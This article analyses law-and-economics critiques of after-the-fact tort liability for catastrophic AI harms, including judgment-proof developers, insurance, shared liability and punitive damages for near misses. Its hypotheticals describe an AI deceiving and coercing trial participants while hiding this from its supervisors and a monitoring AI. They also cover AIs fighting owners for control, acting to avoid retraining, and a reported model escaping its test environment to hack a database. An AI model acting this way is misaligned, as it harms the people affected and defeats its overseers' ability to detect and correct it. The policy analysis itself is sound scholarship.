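# Law-and-economics critiques of after-the-fact liability for catastrophic AI harms

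## When does economics favour lawsuits over safety rules?

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully or dangerously caused to others. Injured people enforce it by suing in the civil courts, and if they win, they receive compensatory damages, which is money to make good their loss. Economists call this ex post liability because payment follows the harm. Under ex ante regulation, a legislature or an agency sets rules, grants licences or sends inspectors before any harm has happened. Aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production are subject to both. Scholars disagree about which of the two to rely on more for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, especially where the harm could be a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon.

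Tort law has two main rules for when an injurer pays. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. In an example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. A court applying negligence must decide whether the company's containment was good enough, while under strict liability the victims need only show that the company's activity caused the damage. Negligence is the ordinary rule in American law, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field by the Harvard economist Steven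 Shavell. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law review article by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, finds that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Economists value liability chiefly for its effect on behaviour. Much of the risk from releasing an AI model is an externality, a cost that falls on others while the developer collects the revenue. If the developer must pay for the injuries, it has a reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil builds his case for liability on this point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax on emissions works better than lawsuits because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount to the danger,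 but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse with AI, because an agency would struggle to calculate the right tax on a developer's decisions, while victims will more often be able to trace a harm to a particular system and its maker.

Developers also create benefits for others, and liability does not reward them for doing so. Suppose a release would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people benefits worth $300 million and cause expected harm of $200 million. Society would gain $200 million on balance, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $100 million and so would not release the model. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a court can weigh the benefits of a release before deciding whether it was careless. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax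 credits and prizes.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how often a company engages in a risky activity. Shavell shows that both rules lead an injurer to take the right precautions if courts set the standard of care correctly. Some risk usually remains, and under negligence a careful injurer does not pay for the resulting harm, so it engages in the activity too much. Weil argues that this gap is serious for AI, where there may be no known precaution against the dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

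### Shavell's four determinants

The argument so far assumes that the injurer will pay. The standard economic account of when that assumption holds, and of when rules do better, comes from two papers Shavell wrote in the early 1980s. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between lawsuits and rules depends on four things: whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

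Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), uses everyday examples to show where liability works. If a man cuts down a tree in his backyard and it hits the neighbour's garage, liability handles the case well, because he knows the tree better than any agency could, he can probably afford to pay for the garage, and it is clear who did the damage. Liability works less well for a collapsing dam or a hotel fire, where the damage can exceed what the owner is able to pay. It also works less well for lung cancer from asbestos, which may appear long after the exposure and could have other causes, and the victim may never find out whom to sue. These examples support Shavell's general view that ordinary accidents belong mainly to liability, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

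Administrative cost favours lawsuits, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs. Shavell (2012) makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage probably matters little for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of companies to inspect and the cost of inspecting them is tiny compared with the harms at issue.

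A short formula captures the two determinants that concern payment. Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm, which falls as x rises, and H the size of the harm. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

Now let A be the developer's assets and q the chance that a court holds it liable once harm has happened. A developer under strict liability minimises something smaller:

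x + q·p(x)·min(A, H)

min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H, since nobody can pay more than they own. If q is 1 and A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same, and the self-interested developer does exactly what society wants. Otherwise the developer behaves as though the harm were only q·min(A, H). Shavell writes h for harm and y for assets, and his q is the chance of a lawsuit; here q also accounts for anything else that could stop an injury from leading to a judgment.

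Shavell's numerical example shows how much this matters. The chance of an accident in it is p(x) = e^(−x/10), where x is the number of dollars spent on care. For a firm that would cause $100,000 of harm, the socially optimal spending is about $92, which reduces the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000. If the firm owns only $60,000 and faces a 50 per cent chance of suit, it acts as though the harm were $30,000. It then spends about $80, or $12 less, and the chance of an accident more than triples to 1 in 3,000.

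The main critiques of liability for AI catastrophes concern developers' limited assets and their chance of escaping judgment. Critics say that the damage could far exceed what any developer owns, that victims may be unable to prove who or what caused it, and that no working court may remain after a large enough disaster. Because the two weaknesses multiply, a developer whose assets cover a tenth of the harm and which has an even chance of escaping judgment faces an expected liability of a twentieth of the harm.

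The effect of regulation does not depend on a firm's assets (A) or its chance of being sued (q), because the developer must comply before it may operate. But in Shavell's model, the regulator knows how harm varies across firms and cannot tell which firm is which, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average. Firms that pose little risk then spend too much on care, and dangerous firms spend too little. In the example, the harm firms could do ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard is $86.12. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance. It does worse when they have $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance.

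Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, and that the regulatory standard should then be lower than it would be under regulation alone. A lower standard saves harmless firms money, while more dangerous firms still exceed it because they know what they could be sued for. When firms are richest and easiest to sue, the best standard falls from $86.12 under regulation alone to $70 when both are used. In the middle case, it falls to $76. When firms are poorest, it stays at $86.12 because no firm does more than the rule requires, so liability adds nothing.

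The case for combining lawsuits with safety rules therefore fails when a company's assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, as the critics say they are for AI catastrophes. In such cases, the best safety standard under the model is as strict as it would be if lawsuits did not exist. This is not a reason to abolish liability, because a developer that could never pay for an epidemic can still pay for a fraud or a crashed network.

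### Who knows the risk better?

Defenders of liability put most weight on knowledge, the first of Shavell's determinants. Weil argues that agencies are less able to understand frontier AI than the laboratories that train the models. Even capable regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and where a rule is plainly worth its cost, a developer that expects to pay for harm would probably do what it requires anyway. He also doubts that adequate rules can be written. Regulators can order nuclear power stations to be made safe because engineers know how to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability would ensure safety. Rules can compel companies to adopt established practices, he argues, but strict liability also gives them a financial reason to look for new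 ones.

Weil's claim is bolder than the one in Shavell's model, where the regulator knows which precautions work and how well, and lacks only the details of each firm. On Weil's account, the regulator does not know what works, but neither do the developers. Their superior knowledge is therefore worth less than it first appears, and they may judge precautions badly even if no one else is better placed to judge them.

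Weil's case for lawsuits rests partly on timing. Any policy for reducing risk needs an estimate of its size. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury makes it after a specific system has failed, when the manner of the failure has revealed something about how dangerous the system was. The jury can also hear expert witnesses from both sides. This is an advantage in setting damages, but it helps less with prevention because the developer chose its precautions before the failure, without the jury's information. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, add to Shavell's framework the point that regulation can also produce knowledge while firms can still use it. The expert witnesses may also not be very independent, because many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies, as Van der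 Merwe and colleagues note.

Their stronger objection is that liability relies on each developer's own estimate of the risk, and the developers most eager to release will tend to be those with the lowest estimates, whether or not those estimates are right. They liken this to the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who has most overvalued the prize. Suppose that a certain kind of model would earn $600 million and cause expected harm of $1 billion, and that five developers, each fully liable and able to pay, estimate the harm at $0.4, $0.7, $1.0, $1.3 and $1.6 billion. Their average estimate is exactly right, and four of them hold back. But the developer with the $0.4 billion estimate releases the model, at an expected net loss to society of $400 million, even though nothing is wrong with A or q.

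Shavell had already analysed a version of the problem. In an extension of his model, part of the potential harm is common to all firms and only the regulator knows its size. In his example, that part is equally likely to be zero, $10,000 or $20,000, and the firms act on an estimate of $10,000. If they are right, the best standard alongside liability is $70. If the figure is actually $20,000, the best standard rises to $81, because it must also make up for the firms' underestimate. If the figure is zero, no standard is needed. This analysis assumes that the regulator knows more than the firms, which Weil denies. But an agency could have some advantage even without a better understanding of any one AI model, because it could compare test results from several rival companies, which none of them can do alone.

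Van der Merwe and colleagues also object that tort law develops slowly because courts make it case by case. A judgment can take years or even decades, and most viable claims end in a settlement that creates no precedent. Meanwhile, developers have to guess what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. Weil accepts the concern but replies that legislatures can set the liability rules in advance by statute. He also points out that the expectation of having to pay shapes a company's decisions, and that it can do so before any court awards damages.

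The reply meets the objection about delay, but Weil's version of tort law needs legislatures to act, while existing tort law applies even when they are deadlocked. A statute also does not correct a developer's mistaken belief that its model is safe. For that, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would bring in an underwriter with a more cautious view of the risk. He admits that this is a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation.

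### The American position in 2026

In October 2026 the argument turned to federal policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. President Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

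Existing law offers this policy uncertain support. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue AI agents or how careful a developer must be, a gap that van der Merwe and colleagues had predicted. In its 2026 legislative framework, the White House opposed a new AI regulator, but according to Digital Health Insights it also warned against "open-ended liability" and recommended that states not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If that recommendation covers civil damages, it would set q to zero when a terrorist misuses a model, however careless the developer had been.

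Legislation of the kind Weil wants has been hard to pass even for smaller harms. In August, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that Congress was still divided over whether technology companies owe their users a duty of care in protecting children online. Meanwhile, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over alleged wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance, all involving harms far smaller than the disasters at issue here.

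Ramakrishnan's position has moved in the opposite direction from the administration's. In May 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that, if forced to choose, one should probably prefer regulation to tort law. That September he argued in the *Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that detailed government rules might be premature because the understanding of AI safety was at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that ex ante regulation was urgently required. He explains in a footnote that the understanding is still at an early stage, but the dangerous capabilities are now emerging. Elsewhere in the article he cites a June 2026 report by OpenAI that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and an incident in which another OpenAI model escaped its test environment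 to hack a different company's database.

One of his two reasons for waiting no longer applies. The other still does, and it is close to Weil's point that nobody can yet write rules that guarantee safety. The regulation he now wants would require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and would empower officials or independent firms to check that they do so competently. An agency can demand this without knowing in advance what a safe model looks like. He would keep tort law as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence. But he no longer thinks it can be the main instrument, partly because the threat of damages cannot make a company take proper account of a harm many times larger than everything it owns.

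## Does liability still deter when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay?

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that such a company spends too little on care and takes up activities it should avoid, because it pays nothing more for harm beyond its assets.

In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. He notes that a safety rule corrects only the underspending, because a company that obeys the rule still does not pay for the harm it still causes.

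### A $5 billion developer and a $200 billion catastrophe

In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer that has $5 billion and could cause a catastrophe with $200 billion of damage. Without precautions, the risk is 2 per cent. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime, each costing more than the last and reducing the risk further. The totals below use his figures, but the calculations are not his. Each total is the cost of care plus the risk multiplied by the loss, which is $200 billion for society but only $5 billion for a strictly liable developer.

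| Safety regime | Cost of care | Risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime, even though it leaves the risk ten times as high as the comprehensive regime, which is best for society. Under the basic regime, the expected harm is $2 billion, of which the developer bears $50 million and the public bears the rest.

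The decision to release the model is distorted too. If the release would earn $100 million before these costs, the developer expects a $40 million profit and goes ahead. Yet even with the best precautions, the release would cost society $400 million, so it would be worthwhile only if other people gained at least $300 million from it.

### Does negligence do better than strict liability?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer that can't pay for the full damage better incentives than strict liability does. Under strict liability, more care only makes bankruptcy less likely, whereas under negligence, reasonable care can save the company even if the catastrophe happens. He adds that the company's lawyers can use this argument to persuade its executives to follow best practice. Shavell had proved a general version of the result, showing that injurers whose assets are somewhat smaller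 than the harm can still take the right amount of care under negligence when they would take too little under strict liability.

In the example, whether negligence helps depends on which regime courts require. If reasonable care means the advanced regime, complying costs $50 million, while the cheapest negligent option, the basic regime, costs $60 million including expected liability. The developer complies, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million and the developer prefers to be negligent. Expected liability under the basic regime is 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so a self-interested developer won't spend another $190 million to avoid it under any rule about fault. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stricter regimes, but on his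 figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

A richer developer has more to lose, so the comprehensive regime becomes its cheapest choice once its assets reach about $30 billion under negligence, if courts require that regime, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability only for developers with assets between those two figures. If courts require only the advanced regime, negligence helps developers with between $4 billion and $8 billion, a range that includes Ramakrishnan's. Above $37.5 billion, that lower standard does harm, because a developer would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability but only the advanced one under negligence.

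The ranking of strict liability and negligence also depends on whether economists model care as spending or effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, whereas Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort. In his later survey, Shavell explains that
 safety spending effectively costs less for a company that might go bankrupt, because its victims would otherwise have taken some of that money. This discount is tiny when accidents are rare. In the example, it reduces the developer's cost under the basic regime from $60 million to $59.9 million and does not change the developer's choice.

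### Gambling when ruin is the worst outcome

A developer that can lose only what it owns may also prefer the more dangerous of two projects. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, both releases carry the same 1 per cent risk of bankruptcy, so the developer chooses the more profitable one. If that release earned $1 billion more than the safer one, it would also add $40 billion of expected damage. A negligence rule could restrain the developer if the safer release gave it a better chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful.

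The risk of ordinary business failure can weaken deterrence further. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt from either poor profits or an accident. If poor profits are the greater danger, the company spends even less on care than Shavell's analysis predicts. If an accident is the greater danger, it may spend more than is efficient, because its owners want to keep the company's future profits. Trout thinks most AI startups are in the first group, since they are losing money quickly and fear falling behind their rivals more than they fear a rare catastrophe.

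### How much could the leading developers pay?

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites two disasters for scale: Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In mid-2025, according to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion, xAI at $80 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. The largest technology companies could probably have paid for damage on the scale of Katrina's, but no developer could have paid for the pandemic. Even ten times OpenAI's valuation would have covered less than a fifth of its cost.

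Victims could collect much less than these valuations suggest. A startup's value lies largely in its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Investors might also sell their shares after a disaster.

A company's valuation, however, is a better guide to deterrence than its cash, because the owners of a ruined company also lose its future profits. By that measure, all three startups exceeded the $37.5 billion threshold in the worked example. If liability had been certain, the threat of a $200 billion judgment would have led them to choose the comprehensive regime, even though xAI and Anthropic could not have paid it. A 50% chance of escaping judgment would double the threshold to $75 billion, which is more than Anthropic was worth.

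The critics' argument is much stronger for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would cut the risk of a $16 trillion loss from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The precaution would save society $8 billion in expected harm, but a company worth $300 billion would save only $150 million, so it would not take the precaution.

Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main weakness in the industry's incentives. He thinks the technology giants could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Many smaller startups, such as Mistral and Cohere, could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors put in more money. But he does not expect that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thinks the race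 for market share, founders' optimism and the ease with which rivals can copy safety research do more than the judgment-proof problem to reduce spending on safety.

Trout may be right about losses of $20 billion. But that is less than a sixth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he chose the figure because insurers could cover it. His finding doesn't establish what happens with the much larger losses that worry the critics.

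### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough cover by choice. Shavell notes that if an injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never otherwise have to bear. Compulsion solves this problem, and the premium makes the company pay in advance for harm it could not pay for afterwards. If Ramakrishnan's developer had to insure the full $200 billion at a fair price, its premium would be $2 billion under the basic regime but only $200 million under the comprehensive one. It would therefore choose the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million.

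This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its client is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than when its own money was at stake. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. In the AI example, a fully insured developer whose premium did not depend on its precautions would take none, and the risk would return to 2 per cent. Trout reports that Weil would therefore prefer insurance that pays only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. That would keep the developer's $5 billion at stake, but if the insurer still could not observe its care, the developer would take no more precautions than under the basic regime.

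Private insurers also cannot provide $200 billion of cover for one company. If the developer added $20 billion of cover, Trout's upper limit, to its own $5 billion, and its premium reflected its precautions, it would choose the advanced regime at a total cost of $175 million over the comprehensive one at $225 million. The insurance would halve the risk but leave it five times as high as it should be. A requirement can also be too strict. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may exclude companies with few assets from activities they should be able to carry on.

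Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could do more than price risk. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. He expects insurers to be most useful against large accidents that hurt people other than a developer's customers, since developers face little market penalty for those. He would have governments require cover only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own jointly. Such an insurer could fund safety research without worrying about which of its clients outcompeted the others. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it wholly owns.

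The record of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in their sceptical article *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability through legal manoeuvres, and cites earlier work in which Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods argue that lawyers' efforts to keep information about breaches confidential have made cybersecurity worse. Other critics he cites have found insurers underpricing policies to win business and rewarding clients for superficial compliance. Trout's single insurer would not have to compete on price, but it would still have to judge precautions that the developers themselves do not fully understand.

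Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, prepared generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. Existing policies already offered little cover for a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they also limit what the insurer pays on any one claim. Small losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements, were mostly insured when he wrote, but he warned that this could change quickly.

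### Making the rest of the industry pay

Friedman would have other developers cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay, an idea he takes from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Companies would then have a financial reason to watch one another and share safety tools. In Ramakrishnan's example, the other developers would be liable for the $195 billion that the responsible company could not pay. If that company moved from the basic regime to the comprehensive one, their expected bill would fall from $1.95 billion to $195 million, so they would gain even if they paid the extra $190 million for its precautions themselves.

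Shared liability could create its own moral hazard, because a developer might take more risks if its rivals were going to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own assets first. But bankruptcy could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or pass its technology to a less careful owner, so he also considers helping a company before it fails, perhaps with loans that it must repay. He points out that judgment-proof companies already take risks at their victims' expense. Under shared liability, the rivals who would have to pay would at least be in a position to object.

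However, the basic regime remains the developer's cheapest choice even when it must exhaust its assets first. The scheme depends on developers being able to inspect a competitor's work and press that competitor to change. Friedman's formula also gives a developer little direct reward for care, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size. A careful developer could owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

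The American nuclear industry already shares liability in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator must buy private insurance, all operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds that insurance, and the Act caps their total liability. Trout argues for a comparable system for AI, in which the developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, regardless of fault, up to a limit. He credits the Act with bringing private insurers into the nuclear market, which both insurers and operators had considered unworkable without government support. But the government charged operators roughly flat rates for its own cover, so a safer operator saved little. It later phased out that cover in favour of the shared industry fund.

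Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI. A legal cap has the same effect on incentives as bankruptcy, since a developer that has reached it pays nothing for further harm. Trout proposes that the government insure losses that private insurance cannot cover and charge each developer according to its risk, which would amount to a tax. Shavell shows why this could work for a company with limited assets. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for a $1 million accident, but it can pay $10,000 for a 1 per cent risk of causing one. The government would still have to calculate the right charge, which Weil expects an agency to find difficult.

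### Making directors pay

Shavell also considers extending liability to people who control the injurer and have money of their own. Courts can sometimes hold shareholders liable by "piercing the corporate veil", which means setting aside the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Trout counts Elon Musk's fortune, about $374 billion in 2025, among the reasons xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof than other startups. But victims could rely on that money only if a court could make Musk pay or he chose to contribute it.

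Personal liability for directors would add little to what victims receive. A director with $50 million could cover only 0.025% of a $200 billion loss. Personal liability could still affect decisions, because directors would be spending the company's money on precautions to protect their own wealth. A director might approve an extra $190 million for the comprehensive regime even though the company's finances do not justify it. The prospect of personal ruin could also counteract the tendency Trout describes for managers who hold their posts for a few years to neglect dangers unlikely to materialise in that time.

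This incentive would largely disappear if the company or an insurer agreed to pay the directors' damages. If nobody could do so, directors might block releases that mainly benefited the public. Directors can also lack the money to pay in full, and once damages exceed a director's wealth, that director loses no more money if the catastrophe is worse. The threat of prison does not depend on wealth, which is why Shavell includes criminal liability among the possible remedies, but he notes that it is costly for society to impose.

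## What can liability do about a catastrophe that no court could compensate?

Insurance, industry funds and directors' personal wealth can increase what victims collect, but only if victims are alive to sue and courts still exist to hear them. Human extinction would leave neither. A social collapse might leave survivors, but they could not enforce a judgment, however much money the developer had set aside. The chance of being held liable, q, would fall to zero, and so would the developer's expected payment.

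Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could in practice enforce an award of compensation. This includes disasters that the courts would survive but that would bankrupt the developer and its insurer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he agrees with the critics that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes.

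Weil gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company has a 50 per cent chance of earning $100 billion from a model that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss to the world is therefore $80 billion, which is more than the company's expected revenue of $50 billion. The company would still go ahead, because its owners bear only a tiny part of the loss.

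A law that applies only after a disaster does not change this calculation. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for developers whose models cause catastrophic harm. That would help victims if the developer were still solvent and the courts still working, but it could not deter a developer from risking extinction.

### Charging for the near miss

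Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a limited harm that a court can still compensate. If the accident shows that a much larger catastrophe could have happened, the court would add punitive damages, which is money awarded beyond the victims' loss to punish or deter. Weil calls such an accident a near miss or a warning shot.

In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants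 as punitive damages. Each receives $20 million, 200 times the compensation for their own loss.

A punitive award of $2 billion matches the risk only if the kind of accident that triggers it was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million in punitive damages when it deployed the system. The court would have to award $20 billion to bring that expected payment up to $2 billion. A developer with $5 billion could not pay that, so its expected payment would be at most $500 million, a quarter of the expected harm.

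Weil's general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for the chance of an accident:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger risk. If the $10 million accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, CT is $1 million and the award rises tenfold. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would remove this correction.

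For the gravest risks, even the corrected award may be too large to collect. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would require $80 billion in punitive damages. A company worth $300 billion could pay the damages for a risk of up to about 1 in 270,000, but any further increase in the risk would cost it nothing. Weil's scheme therefore reduces the sum a company must be able to pay, but the company could still be judgment-proof.

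Under American wrongful death law, relatives in almost every state can sue for what they lost, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. If courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would do this, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar scheme in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing or acting, and it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many others, but he wants a policy that would help greatly if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Because the scenario requires so many things to go wrong together, he expects many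 near misses for every catastrophe. He would impose strict liability, require insurance and set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the victims' loss. Legislators would choose M, a sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. The exponent k is how many of the following eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing property.

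If three of these contributed to the clinical-trial accident (agency, deception and negligent monitoring), M is $1 million and F is 2, the developer owes $88 million. F would have to be about 5.7 for the developer to owe the $2.01 billion it would owe under Weil's scheme. But with that multiplier, the developer would owe about $12 trillion for an accident that did the same $10 million of damage and met all eight conditions. The formula is easy to calculate, but its results depend heavily on F, and nobody knows how to choose F.

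Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil considers that formula's equal weights arbitrary and points out that many of its conditions are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use judgment. His own formula follows the risk more closely, but its inputs are much harder to estimate. If someone found a good approximation with simpler inputs, he would be content for a legislature to make it binding.

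### Will near misses come, and will they be the right ones?

Both schemes depend on accidents that stop short of catastrophe. Weil admits that his would fail if developers could be confident that such accidents were unlikely. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do great harm without getting caught. Weil replied that such a system might still act early and fail. Waiting is also risky for the system if its developers are likely to retrain it and change its goals. This is some reason to expect near misses, but a system that was better at judging its chances would make fewer failed attempts.

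Weil adds that the scheme can work even if no near miss ever happens. If a statute sets out the liability in advance, developers only have to expect that a near miss would probably come before a catastrophe. This answers the worry that courts would need a long series of accidents to make the threat of liability credible. It doesn't help with a developer that has good reason to think its first serious failure will be the catastrophe itself.

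A near miss could also come too late to make the developer more careful. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing ruinous damages may "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He is describing a company that has already caused enormous harm, but a large punitive award could have the same effect. For example, a developer with $5 billion that expects to lose a $20 billion case has little more to lose from another accident. A successful new model might save it, so it has a reason to rush the release.

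Developers may also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the clinical-trial example, a fix that stopped the harm to patients but left the 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe in place would save the developer $2.01 billion. A fix that halved that risk but did not help the patients would save it only $1 billion.

Weil therefore limits punitive damages to cases in which precautions against the plaintiff's harm would also tend to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The last part of his formula measures this connection as an elasticity. The elasticity is 1 if measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent.

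Suppose that the trial system also made simple dosing errors, which cost other patients $10 million. The elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing errors, with an average of 0.6. The deceived patients would then share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the other patients about $330 million. If the developer eliminated only the dosing errors, the deceived patients would receive the full $2 billion, so the developer would save nothing on punitive damages. To pay less, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe or eliminate compensable accidents altogether. Weil's condition concentrates punitive damages on the most relevant accidents, but a developer with no compensable accidents would pay none. Weil acknowledges that the scheme could fail in this way.

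### Recklessness and high multiples

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The developer in the clinical-trial example probably believed that its system was safe, so the participants would struggle to prove either. According to Ramakrishnan, plaintiffs might have a stronger claim to punitive damages when a developer defends its release of a dangerous model by arguing that it could not reduce the risk. That defense comes close to admitting that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

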